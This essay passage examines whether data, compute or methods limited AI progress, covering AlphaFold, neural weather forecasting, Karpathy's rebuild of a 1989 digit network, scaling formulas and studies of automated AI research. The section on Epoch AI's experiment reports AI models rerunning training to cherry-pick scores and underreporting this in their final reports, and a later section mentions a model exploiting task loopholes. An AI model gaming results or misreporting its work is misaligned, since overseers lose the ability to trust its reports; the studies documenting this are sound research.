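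The jump from 2018 to 2020 is even harder to explain by new structures. AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures made public by April 30, 2018, before entrants in that year's contest submitted their predictions. DeepMind had won that contest too, with an earlier AlphaFold of a completely different design. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that in 2020 about two thirds of the 96 test structures had a prediction that rivaled experiment, and that other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four.

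Lupas's group contributed one of the test proteins, whose structure it had failed to work out from X-ray measurements for almost ten years. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough for the group to solve it. Since then the scores have leveled off. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because the predictions are about as close to the measurements as they can get.

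### How AlphaFold 2 works

1. A search program looks through databases of protein sequences for the target's relatives in other organisms and lines them up position by position. Two positions that tend to change together over the course of evolution are probably in contact, because a change in one has to fit the other. The program also looks for relatives with known structures.
2. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the protein. In 48 successive blocks, it uses each table to update the other, and attention sets how much each entry influences the rest.
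3. It also updates the pairs in groups of three. If positions A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The design makes constraints of this kind easy to learn.
4. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network turns and moves them into position.
5. The result goes back into the network three times for further correction.

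Training compares the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones. The network also has to fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences it receives as input, as in BERT. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the more confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on both these and the measured structures. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

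The idea behind the first step was at least as old as the contest, but it worked poorly for years because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Around 2010, researchers began using statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once to separate direct from indirect links, which let them learn much more from existing sequences. Neural networks improved the results again from 2017.

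### Retraining on fewer structures

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program, partly to find out how much data it needs. They first trained it on the full archive and matched the original's accuracy. They then drew random sets of 1,000, 2,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 17,000 protein chains and trained a new network on each.

Ahdritz and colleagues scored accuracy by how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained on the full set of about 132,000 chains, the network peaked at 0.83 early in training. With 10,000 chains, under 8% of the data, it passed 0.81. Accuracy fell gradually with smaller sets and was still 0.64 with 1,000 chains. The first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, which led them to describe the new design as 100 times more data-efficient. That comparison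 is rough because the two systems were tested on different proteins.

The archive passed 10,000 entries in 1999 and 10,000 distinct sequences in 2004. The second date is probably fairer, though slightly late because a random draw of 10,000 chains includes some near-duplicates. This evidence suggests that the archive had enough structures about 16 years before AlphaFold 2 won. The 1994 archive might have been enough to train a network about as good as the 2018 winner.

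There are two reasons to think these dates are too early. First, Ahdritz and colleagues trained networks on the smaller sets only briefly, to save computing, while a fully trained network reaches an accuracy of about 0.90. The extra structures may matter more in the later stages of training, when the network learns rarer features. Second, the random sets have the variety of the modern archive. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the known fold types, or about 6,400 chains, accuracy on the same test proteins was 0.68, worse than with 5,000 chains drawn at random. An archive from 1999 or 2004 would have had less variety than a random sample of today's, though surely more than the set restricted to a tenth of the fold types.

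### The sequence databases came later

All the reduced training sets still came with modern alignments, which depend on sequence databases that were far smaller in 2004. UniProt, the main public collection of protein sequences, grew from 40 million to 81 million sequences between June 2013 and August 2014, and had more than 227 million by the time of *UniProt* (2023). AlphaFold 2 also used a collection of 2.2 billion sequences, many from DNA that researchers extracted from soil and seawater without isolating the organisms.

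The network's accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond 100. A big database matters because it lets more proteins reach 30. Jumper and colleagues tested this by repeating the 2020 contest without some of their sources. Leaving out either of the two large environmental collections lowered accuracy by less than a point of GDT_TS, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

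A loss of 6.1 points would have left AlphaFold 2 far ahead of its rivals. But the network had trained with the full alignments, and the databases that remained were from 2018 and 2020. It is unclear how well it would have done with only the sequences available in 2004, though it would probably have done badly on proteins with few known relatives. For those proteins, data may well have been the limiting factor until the 2010s.

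Computers in 2004 were also too slow to train such a network. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 hours on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics card rated at 19.5 trillion ordinary operations a second. The fast 2003 desktop processor used in the comparison with GPT would have needed about 280 years at full speed. A hundred good graphics cards from 2008 could have done the same arithmetic in two weeks, but the network would not have fit into their memory without major changes. By the mid-2010s the structures, many sequences and adequate machines were available, but nobody had yet designed the network. Jumper and colleagues built it from attention, BERT's training task and several new ideas, so a lack of methods seems to explain the last few years of the wait.

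### Turning weather observations into a dataset

Physics-based forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between its cells. They need the starting state of every cell, which observations don't provide. Balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure different things at different times, and large areas of ocean have few direct measurements.

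A reanalysis fills the gaps in past weather records. It starts with a short forecast from the previous state and corrects it toward the observations, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. If the forecast for a town is 10 °C, a thermometer reads 12 °C, and both have the same typical error, the best estimate is 11 °C. If the thermometer's typical error is half as large, its reading gets four times the weight, and the estimate is 11.6 °C. The corrected state is the starting point for the next short forecast, and the process repeats through the decades. Using the same version of the program throughout keeps software changes from looking like changes in the weather.

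ERA5, the reanalysis that most neural weather models are trained on, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It gives the state of the atmosphere every hour on a grid with a spacing of about 31 km. By January 2019 the public could download the record from 1979 onward, the period with good satellite coverage, and the centre later extended it back to 1940.

### Neural forecasts from 2022

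In February 2022 Ryan Keisler described a neural network that roughly matched leading physics-based forecasts on a coarse grid of one degree, or about 111 km at the equator. Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November and DeepMind's GraphCast in December, both on quarter-degree grids. For the large-scale pressure pattern five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's typical error was about 11% lower than that of the European centre's main forecast. GraphCast beat the same forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length. Both results appeared in journals in 2023.

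GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier and predicts the state six hours from now. Its prediction then becomes the current state for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. DeepMind trained it on data from 1979 to 2017, which contain about 57,000 six-hourly states. That is slightly fewer than the number of training images in MNIST, but each state has some 235 million numbers.

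Weather services adopted the method quickly. The European centre put its own neural model into regular use in February 2025, and the US weather service followed in December with a model derived from GraphCast. At the start of 2026, both were issuing neural forecasts daily alongside the physics-based ones.

The lag is 43 years from the observations of 1979 to the results of late 2022, but just under four from the release of ERA5. ERA5 was not the first reanalysis, so the shorter lag is weaker evidence for data gating than it seems. A US reanalysis with a grid of about 210 km came out in 1996, and by 2011 the European centre had published ERA-Interim, which also began in 1979 and had a grid of about 80 km, finer than the one Keisler used. ERA5 is more accurate than ERA-Interim, but it's hard to know how much that mattered without a comparison of the same network trained on both.

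Keisler's network trained in about five and a half days on one A100. A good 2008 graphics card, judged by its rated speed for ordinary arithmetic, would have needed at least four months, and again would have had far too little memory. A coarse neural forecast might therefore have been possible some years before ERA5, if someone had known how to design the network. Pangu-Weather, which trained for about two months in total on 192 graphics cards, would have been much harder to produce earlier.

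### Where the two cases differ

Protein researchers had a regular contest, CASP, and weather services scored their forecasts daily, so a better method would have attracted attention at once, and neglect does not explain either delay. Both fields also had good reasons to expect physics-based methods to work best. In 2008 CASP added a category for refining predictions, on the assumption that the last step to atomic accuracy would require simulating physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that the 2020 results suggest otherwise.

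In weather forecasting, however, the physics-based method produced the training data. The European centre's forecasting program made the ERA5 reanalysis, much as the BerkeleyParser supplied millions of parsed sentences to the network that overtook it. The neural models in daily use still start from estimates of the atmosphere's state that such programs help to produce. A long, detailed reanalysis takes a supercomputer, so part of the apparent wait for data was a wait for computing power. The dependence on physics-based programs may be temporary. In late 2024 researchers at the centre described a network that learned from observations alone and made useful forecasts up to five days ahead.

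The standard a neural network had to meet also rose faster in weather forecasting than in protein structure prediction. A program that beat the best protein predictions of 2002 would probably still have been impressive in 2016. But physics-based weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, so a neural forecast good enough to change practice in 2002 would have gone unnoticed twenty years later. Some of the lag in weather forecasting therefore reflects how good the physics-based forecasts were, which neither the age of the observations nor the release date of ERA5 can measure.

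## Experiments that rerun old problems or set AI agents to find new methods

OpenFold's developers trained a modern network on fewer protein structures than usual to see how much the data mattered. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy varied both the data and the methods. He rebuilt a 1989 neural network for recognizing handwritten digits, updated its methods, enlarged its training set, and recorded the error after each change.

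### A 1989 network with later methods

Yann LeCun and colleagues designed the original network to read zip codes, and it may have been the first practical use of a network trained entirely by backpropagation. It was a convolutional network with 9,760 weights, trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. After 23 passes through the training set, which took three days on a Sun workstation, it misclassified 5.0% of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misclassified 4.09%. He then made four changes, keeping each one when he added the next.

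1. He replaced the loss function. The old one compared the ten outputs with targets of 1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and squared the differences. The new one, cross-entropy, turns the outputs into probabilities and is large when the right digit gets a low probability.
2. He replaced the ordinary adjustment of the weights with AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size and also pulls all the weights slightly toward zero.
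3. He shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel. The shifted copies act like a larger dataset, so he trained for 60 passes.
4. He added dropout, replaced the S-shaped function inside each unit with the rule that sets negative numbers to zero, and trained for 80 passes.

Finally, he went back to the rebuilt 1989 network and trained it on 50,000 images, then combined the larger training set with the new methods.

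| Version | Training images | Passes | Training error | Test error | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% | 3 days |
| New loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% | 3 days |
| AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% | 3 days |
| Shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% | 8 days |
| Dropout and new function | 7,291 | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% | 10 days |
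| 1989 methods, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 2.03% | 2.74% | 89 days |
| New methods, more images | 50,000 | | 1.07% | 1.25% | |

The times in the last column are based on each image taking as long to process as it did in 1989. Karpathy's own estimate for the version with dropout is a little higher, at almost 12 days.

The new methods removed 61% of the errors without any new images, while training on nearly seven times as many images removed 33%. On this evidence, a lack of methods held back digit recognition in 1989 more than a lack of data did. Shifting the images by a pixel was both the simplest change and the most useful, cutting the error by 1.4 percentage points. The AT&T group was already distorting digits in this way by the mid-1990s.

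More images would also have helped, but training on them would have taken far more computing. Making 100 passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much work as the original training and would have taken the workstation three months, although fewer passes might have been enough. Karpathy points out that the extra images would not have made the finished network any slower to use.

Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small transformer for images with roughly as many weights, and it did worse than the convolutional network. Several other inventions since 1989, such as skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had traveled back to 1989, he could not have gone much further without a bigger computer.

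He would also have found it much harder to discover the improvements. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to find good settings for their LSTM on the Penn Treebank. That many trials of the 1989 network, at three days each, would have taken one workstation more than 12 years. Karpathy's laptop could do them in a day and a half. Some of the apparent shortage of methods in 1989 was therefore a lack of computing time to test them.

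Karpathy could not use the original images, which are apparently lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and randomly sampled as many as the original dataset had. MNIST's digits come from Census workers and students, not from envelopes, and may be easier to read. That could explain why his copy did better than the original, but so could differences in training, because the 1989 paper leaves out some details. It describes part of the network's wiring only as following a scheme "that will not be discussed here". All of his runs used the same substitute digits, so the ranking of the changes is probably sound, but the gains might have been larger or smaller on real zip codes. He also watched the test error as he worked. The final improvement, from 1.59% to 1.25%, is a difference of seven or eight digits, which could partly be luck.

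### Modern designs on old computers

Hobbyists and small companies have gone further and run recent designs on old machines. In late 2024 EXO Labs ran a small language model on a Windows 98 computer with a Pentium II processor. The model, a transformer with 260,000 weights that writes simple children's stories, produced more than 35 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

This is weak evidence that anyone could have had such a model in 1998. Karpathy trained it on modern hardware, using stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so neither the weights nor the training text existed in 1998. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Generating a 200-token story takes about two operations per weight per token, or 0.1 billion in all, which the 200 MHz processor used in the earlier estimates could do in half a second. Training on 100 million tokens,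 at six operations per weight per token, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or at least nine days on the same processor. That would have been feasible, but someone would first have had to find the design and the right settings, waiting days after each mistake.

Training a model on an old machine is better evidence, but the examples are tiny. The program ATTN-11 trains a transformer with 1,216 weights on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer, and the network learns to reverse a row of eight digits within minutes. Attention could therefore have worked on the hardware of the time, but a programmer would have had no reason to use it for this task, because a few ordinary instructions could reverse the digits.

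### Inventing a method without knowing the answer

Karpathy knew which changes would work because other people had spent 33 years finding out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that removes this advantage. The research group Epoch AI chose a method that people had recently invented and asked AI models that had never seen it to come up with something as good.

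The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), further trains a language model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method and do the entire job, from thinking of an idea to writing the code, running experiments and deciding when to stop.

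Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seems to have been copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that they recognized this. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns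 only briefly, and Sol's didn't mention them.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and making it work.

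Graves's early LSTM papers are missing a step, so they would have caused the same trouble. A speech researcher who was told about a better network in 1998 might have saved less time than Karpathy's smooth series of improvements suggests.

But the test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI picked because it had worked. Many human teams must have tried to improve the same kind of training and failed, and a typical team with 3,000 hours of computing might have done no better than Sol. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

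### Where AI agents already find improvements

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In each of its two case studies, agents instead worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the answer. In six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results.

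Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. In one contest, competitors use a single graphics card to train a network to 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs as quickly as possible. The photographs and the card stay the same, so any improvement must come from the method. When researchers set three AI models to work on it, Claude Fable 5 did best, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. AI systems contributed to four recent improvements listed for a similar contest for small language models. But people made one of the biggest improvements in that contest in October 2024, when they introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights that cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

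Another AI system made one of AlphaFold's calculations more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the problem said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better". GPT-5.6 Sol failed to invent a new training method in Epoch AI's test. But the news site The Decoder reported that it carried out the later stages of a smaller OpenAI model's training on its own, following a fairly vague instruction.

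The historical delays included both kinds of work. Tuning the LSTM on the Treebank and adjusting the amount of blur in elastic deformation were searches with a clear score after each trial. Agents like these could probably have done that work quickly, given enough computing power. It is much less certain that they would have thought of attention, or of the training procedure that LSTM networks needed for TIMIT.

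### Faster research at Anthropic

Epoch AI's experiment tests whether AI can do a research team's work by itself, while METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has estimated how much AI speeds up a team of people. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

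Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, an index combining many test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. This fits Epoch AI's result, since a model can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments without inventing much itself.

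Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, which someone looking only at released models could still argue.

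The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Nobody attributed that change to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models changed similarly in late 2025. The two companies may therefore have sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, with Anthropic about a year behind. If so, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting that method late. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted.

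Even if METR is right, its result does not show what more thinking can achieve with a fixed amount of computing. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing, and Anthropic's researchers already had far more than anyone had in the 1990s.

### Compute as a limit on automated research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster people must be working for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half a unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to supply one and a half units, three times as much as before, to bring the total to two. If methods normally supply two thirds of progress,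 they have to speed up 2.5 times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which their labor and the compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of progress in methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labor, then raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speedup of about 12 times. A tenfold increase here is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which would achieve more than a team of ten people who have to coordinate.

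In this formula, a lack of compute slows research but never stops it, because a hundred times the labor still produces ten times the progress on the same machines. The opposing view is that compute limits how far research can go, because an experiment that needs a month of computing still needs it however quickly its designer thinks, and researchers will eventually have tested everything their machines allow.

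Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that METR's findings count against the most extreme view in this dispute, that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. The findings leave open a more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

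Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because otherwise their ideas must wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. If both triple, progress triples, but tripling labor alone would multiply progress by only 1.8. Counting the additional compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's statement about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can shift machines to experiments without training its main models on more compute. The argument would be stronger with a public figure for how much experiment compute Anthropic added.

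Davidson points out a further difficulty that neither formula includes. Some methods may become useful only at a larger scale, so researchers without big computers could not discover their value. For example, several important inventions since 1989 would have made little difference on Karpathy's small network. Mikolov's recurrent networks also helped more as the training set grew. Someone who tested such ideas correctly on a small machine in the 1990s might still have rejected them.

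### Ten times the research on the same machines

The formulas weren't designed for historical waits, but they allow a rough calculation. The LSTM was introduced in 1997, and a suitable procedure for training it on TIMIT came nine years later, in 2006. With ten times the research labor and no additional compute, progress would be 3.2 times as fast under Cotra's formula and 3.5 times as fast under Tadepalli's. The wait would have been between two and a half and three years.

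That is probably optimistic. At eight days per run, the shortest time estimated earlier for a late-1990s processor, one machine could have completed only about 120 full training runs in that period, and researchers usually need many failures before they find something that works. Small trial networks and more machines would have helped. The estimate also assumes that all research labor is equally productive, whereas Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a great deal of competent work on a problem can fail to produce the idea needed to solve it.

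Additional research would have made less difference for the large plain network on MNIST, because researchers had all the ideas by 2003 but lacked the compute. More research could have shortened the wait only by leading them to a design that needed less compute, and they already had one in the convolutional network.

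## Statistical estimates of what each input contributed

MNIST, TIMIT and the Penn Treebank were public long before neural networks achieved their best results on them, which seems to count against the idea that a lack of data held back progress. The obvious reply is that these and other datasets of the 1990s were too small for the kind of network that later succeeded.

Geoffrey Hinton has given the best-known version of this reply. To explain why backpropagation had disappointed people for so long, he listed four problems: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong function inside each unit. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides by Gao, takes the list from an online history of the field, so the slides add no independent support.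 In a shorter version, Hinton blames only the computers and the datasets.

"Thousands of times too small" fits some datasets better than others. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), much research in the 1990s relied on datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand images, because storage and cameras were expensive and budgets were tight. AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs are thousands of times as many as a few hundred, but only about 165 times as many as the zip code digits of 1989 and 20 times as many as MNIST's images.

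Taken together, Hinton's two figures also weaken the case for data gating. A network a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as many examples, takes about a million times the computation. Without that computation, the extra examples would have been of little use. The 1989 zip code network took three days to train. With a thousand times as many images and the same number of passes, training would have taken more than eight years, even with a network of the same size.

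### The scaling formula

Language models allow a more exact test. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 of them, with different numbers of weights and different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The perplexity is e^L.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
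- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's group put it at 1.69.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Most of the networks that Graves, Zaremba and Melis trained on the Treebank or Wikipedia had 20 to 66 million weights. The table gives the formula's results for networks of 20 and 60 million weights on the Treebank's 0.93 million words (treated as tokens) and on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

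| Text | Weights | Loss from network size | Loss from amount of text | Gain from doubling the weights | Gain from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 20 million | 1.34 | 8.76 | 0.28 | 1.54 |
| Treebank | 60 million | 0.92 | 8.76 | 0.19 | 1.54 |
| Wikipedia | 20 million | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Wikipedia | 60 million | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

On the Treebank, the amount of data limits performance far more than network size does. On Wikipedia, enlarging the network would help more than adding text, even where the two losses are about equal. This is consistent with Graves's results, which showed overfitting on the Treebank and underfitting on Wikipedia. The "too small" objection is therefore right about the Treebank and these networks, but it doesn't apply to text in general.

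However, the Treebank figures are unreliable as amounts. For the smaller network, they add up to a loss of 11.8, or a perplexity of about 130,000. Random guessing among the benchmark's 10,000 words would give a perplexity of 10,000, and the tuned LSTM of Melis and colleagues, with 24 million weights, reached 58. Hoffmann's group trained on at least 5 billion tokens, more than 5,000 times the size of the Treebank, and the same curve may not hold so far outside that range.

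The formula also assumes that the network is trained on each text once, whereas researchers made dozens of passes over the Treebank. Even if fifty passes were worth fifty times as much new text, which greatly overstates their value, the loss from the amount of text would fall to 2.9. That is still more than twice the loss from network size, so repetition alone does not change which loss is larger.

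The constants are also in dispute. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from a chart in the original paper. Their version lowers the loss due to the amount of text on Wikipedia to 0.71 and leaves the loss due to network size nearly unchanged, at 1.39 and 0.95. It gives an even less believable 13.7 for the Treebank.

If enough text means the amount at which the two losses are equal, a network of 20 million weights needs about 760 million tokens with the original constants and 480 million with the refitted ones. Project Gutenberg had about that much text by 2003, and English Wikipedia by 2006 or 2007. Training on 760 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or three months at full speed on a fast desktop processor of 2003. Text and compute were therefore not hopelessly short for a network of this size by then. But the constants describe transformers,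 which did not exist in 2003, and other designs would have needed more text, more compute, or both.

### Image recognition since 2012

The scaling formula describes one kind of network at one date. To estimate what better methods contributed, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected published results for more than 100 programs that classify ImageNet photographs and fitted a formula that includes the year:

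accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. C grows with the logarithm of the training compute, D grows with the logarithm of the number of training images, and both grow with the year. The yearly increases stand for better methods, which achieve higher accuracy with the same compute or images. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy. If σ(D) is 0.8, accuracy can't exceed 80% however much compute is available.

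With the estimated constants, AlexNet's compute factor is 0.71 and its data factor is 0.86, for a predicted accuracy of 61%. Doubling its compute would have added about 1.9 percentage points, and doubling its photographs about 0.4. One more year's improvement in methods would have added 2.9 points. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that image recognition in 2012 would have improved more with better methods or more compute than with more photographs, even though ImageNet is the standard example of a dataset that made a breakthrough possible.

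Erdil and Besiroglu also wanted to divide the credit for the progress from one program to another, but the answer depends on the order in which the changes are made. In Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit network, for example, the error fell from 4.09% to 1.59% with new methods, to 2.74% with more images and to 1.25% with both. If the methods change first, they get credit for 2.50 percentage points and the images for 0.34. If the images change first, they get credit for 1.35 and the methods for 1.49. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, average the credit over every possible order, which gives the methods 2.00 of the 2.84 points, or 70%, and the images 30%.

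Karpathy measured all four combinations. Historical records rarely contain them all, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the missing ones with their fitted formula. Using Shapley values, they attributed between 25% and 70% of each improvement to methods, roughly 30% to 55% to compute, and the rest to additional images. Methods mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Nearly all the benefit of better methods came from using compute more efficiently. Their estimate of how much methods improved the use of the same images was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

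Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier retrained 15 networks and found a slower rate. In their results, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The choice of target explains part of the difference. Methods appear to matter less for an easy target because a researcher can reach it by adding compute to an old design, which might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but less than one month for 88%.

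### Language models since 2012

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added the year to Hoffmann's formula in a similar way. In their version, better methods have the same effect as a steady increase in both the number of weights and the amount of text. They fitted it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published or new scores on the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia text.

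The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated over the nine years from 2014, the results imply that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. The table gives some of the Shapley values from both studies. The third column shows the share due to more compute for images and to larger networks for language. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

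| Earlier system | Later system | Compute or network size | More data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a large transformer for images | 44% | 15% | 42% |
| Recurrent network of 2012 | LSTM of 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM of 2016 | Transformer of 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Recurrent network of 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |

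The third row is the best evidence in either study that a lack of data limited progress, since additional text accounts for nearly half the improvement between 2012 and 2016. But some of the apparent growth in data probably came from researchers moving from the Treebank to text that had been available for years. For example, a standard collection of about 100 million words of Wikipedia appeared in 2016, although Wikipedia had contained that much text since about 2005.

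Ho and colleagues acknowledge a more general problem. Networks and training texts grew in the same years that methods improved, so a statistical fit has trouble separating their effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the people behind the study, describes a related objection from the economist Parker Whitfill. The study's formula assumes that every laboratory has the same methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most computing power also had the best methods, or the worst, the formula confuses the effects of the two, and methods may have improved as much as nine times more slowly than estimated. The essay calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold saving per year. This range is enough to establish that methods improved quickly, but it is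 too wide to settle whether methods or computing power contributed more.

Neither study covers anything before 2012, so the estimates leave out most of the time between the release of MNIST, TIMIT and the Treebank and the arrival of the methods that exploited them, including the years when few people worked on neural networks. Applying the estimates to the 1990s means assuming that a later method would have saved the same proportion of compute on a much smaller machine.

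### Taking a later method back to an earlier machine

This assumption fails for the most important method of the period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it with experiments instead of historical records. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, such as the function inside each unit or the rule for adjusting the weights, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute.

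When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, they measured a combined saving of a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the savings from the separate changes. Even after they added estimates from other work for improvements they hadn't tested, the total saving at this scale stayed below a factor of 100, compared with 22,000 in the study by Ho and colleagues.

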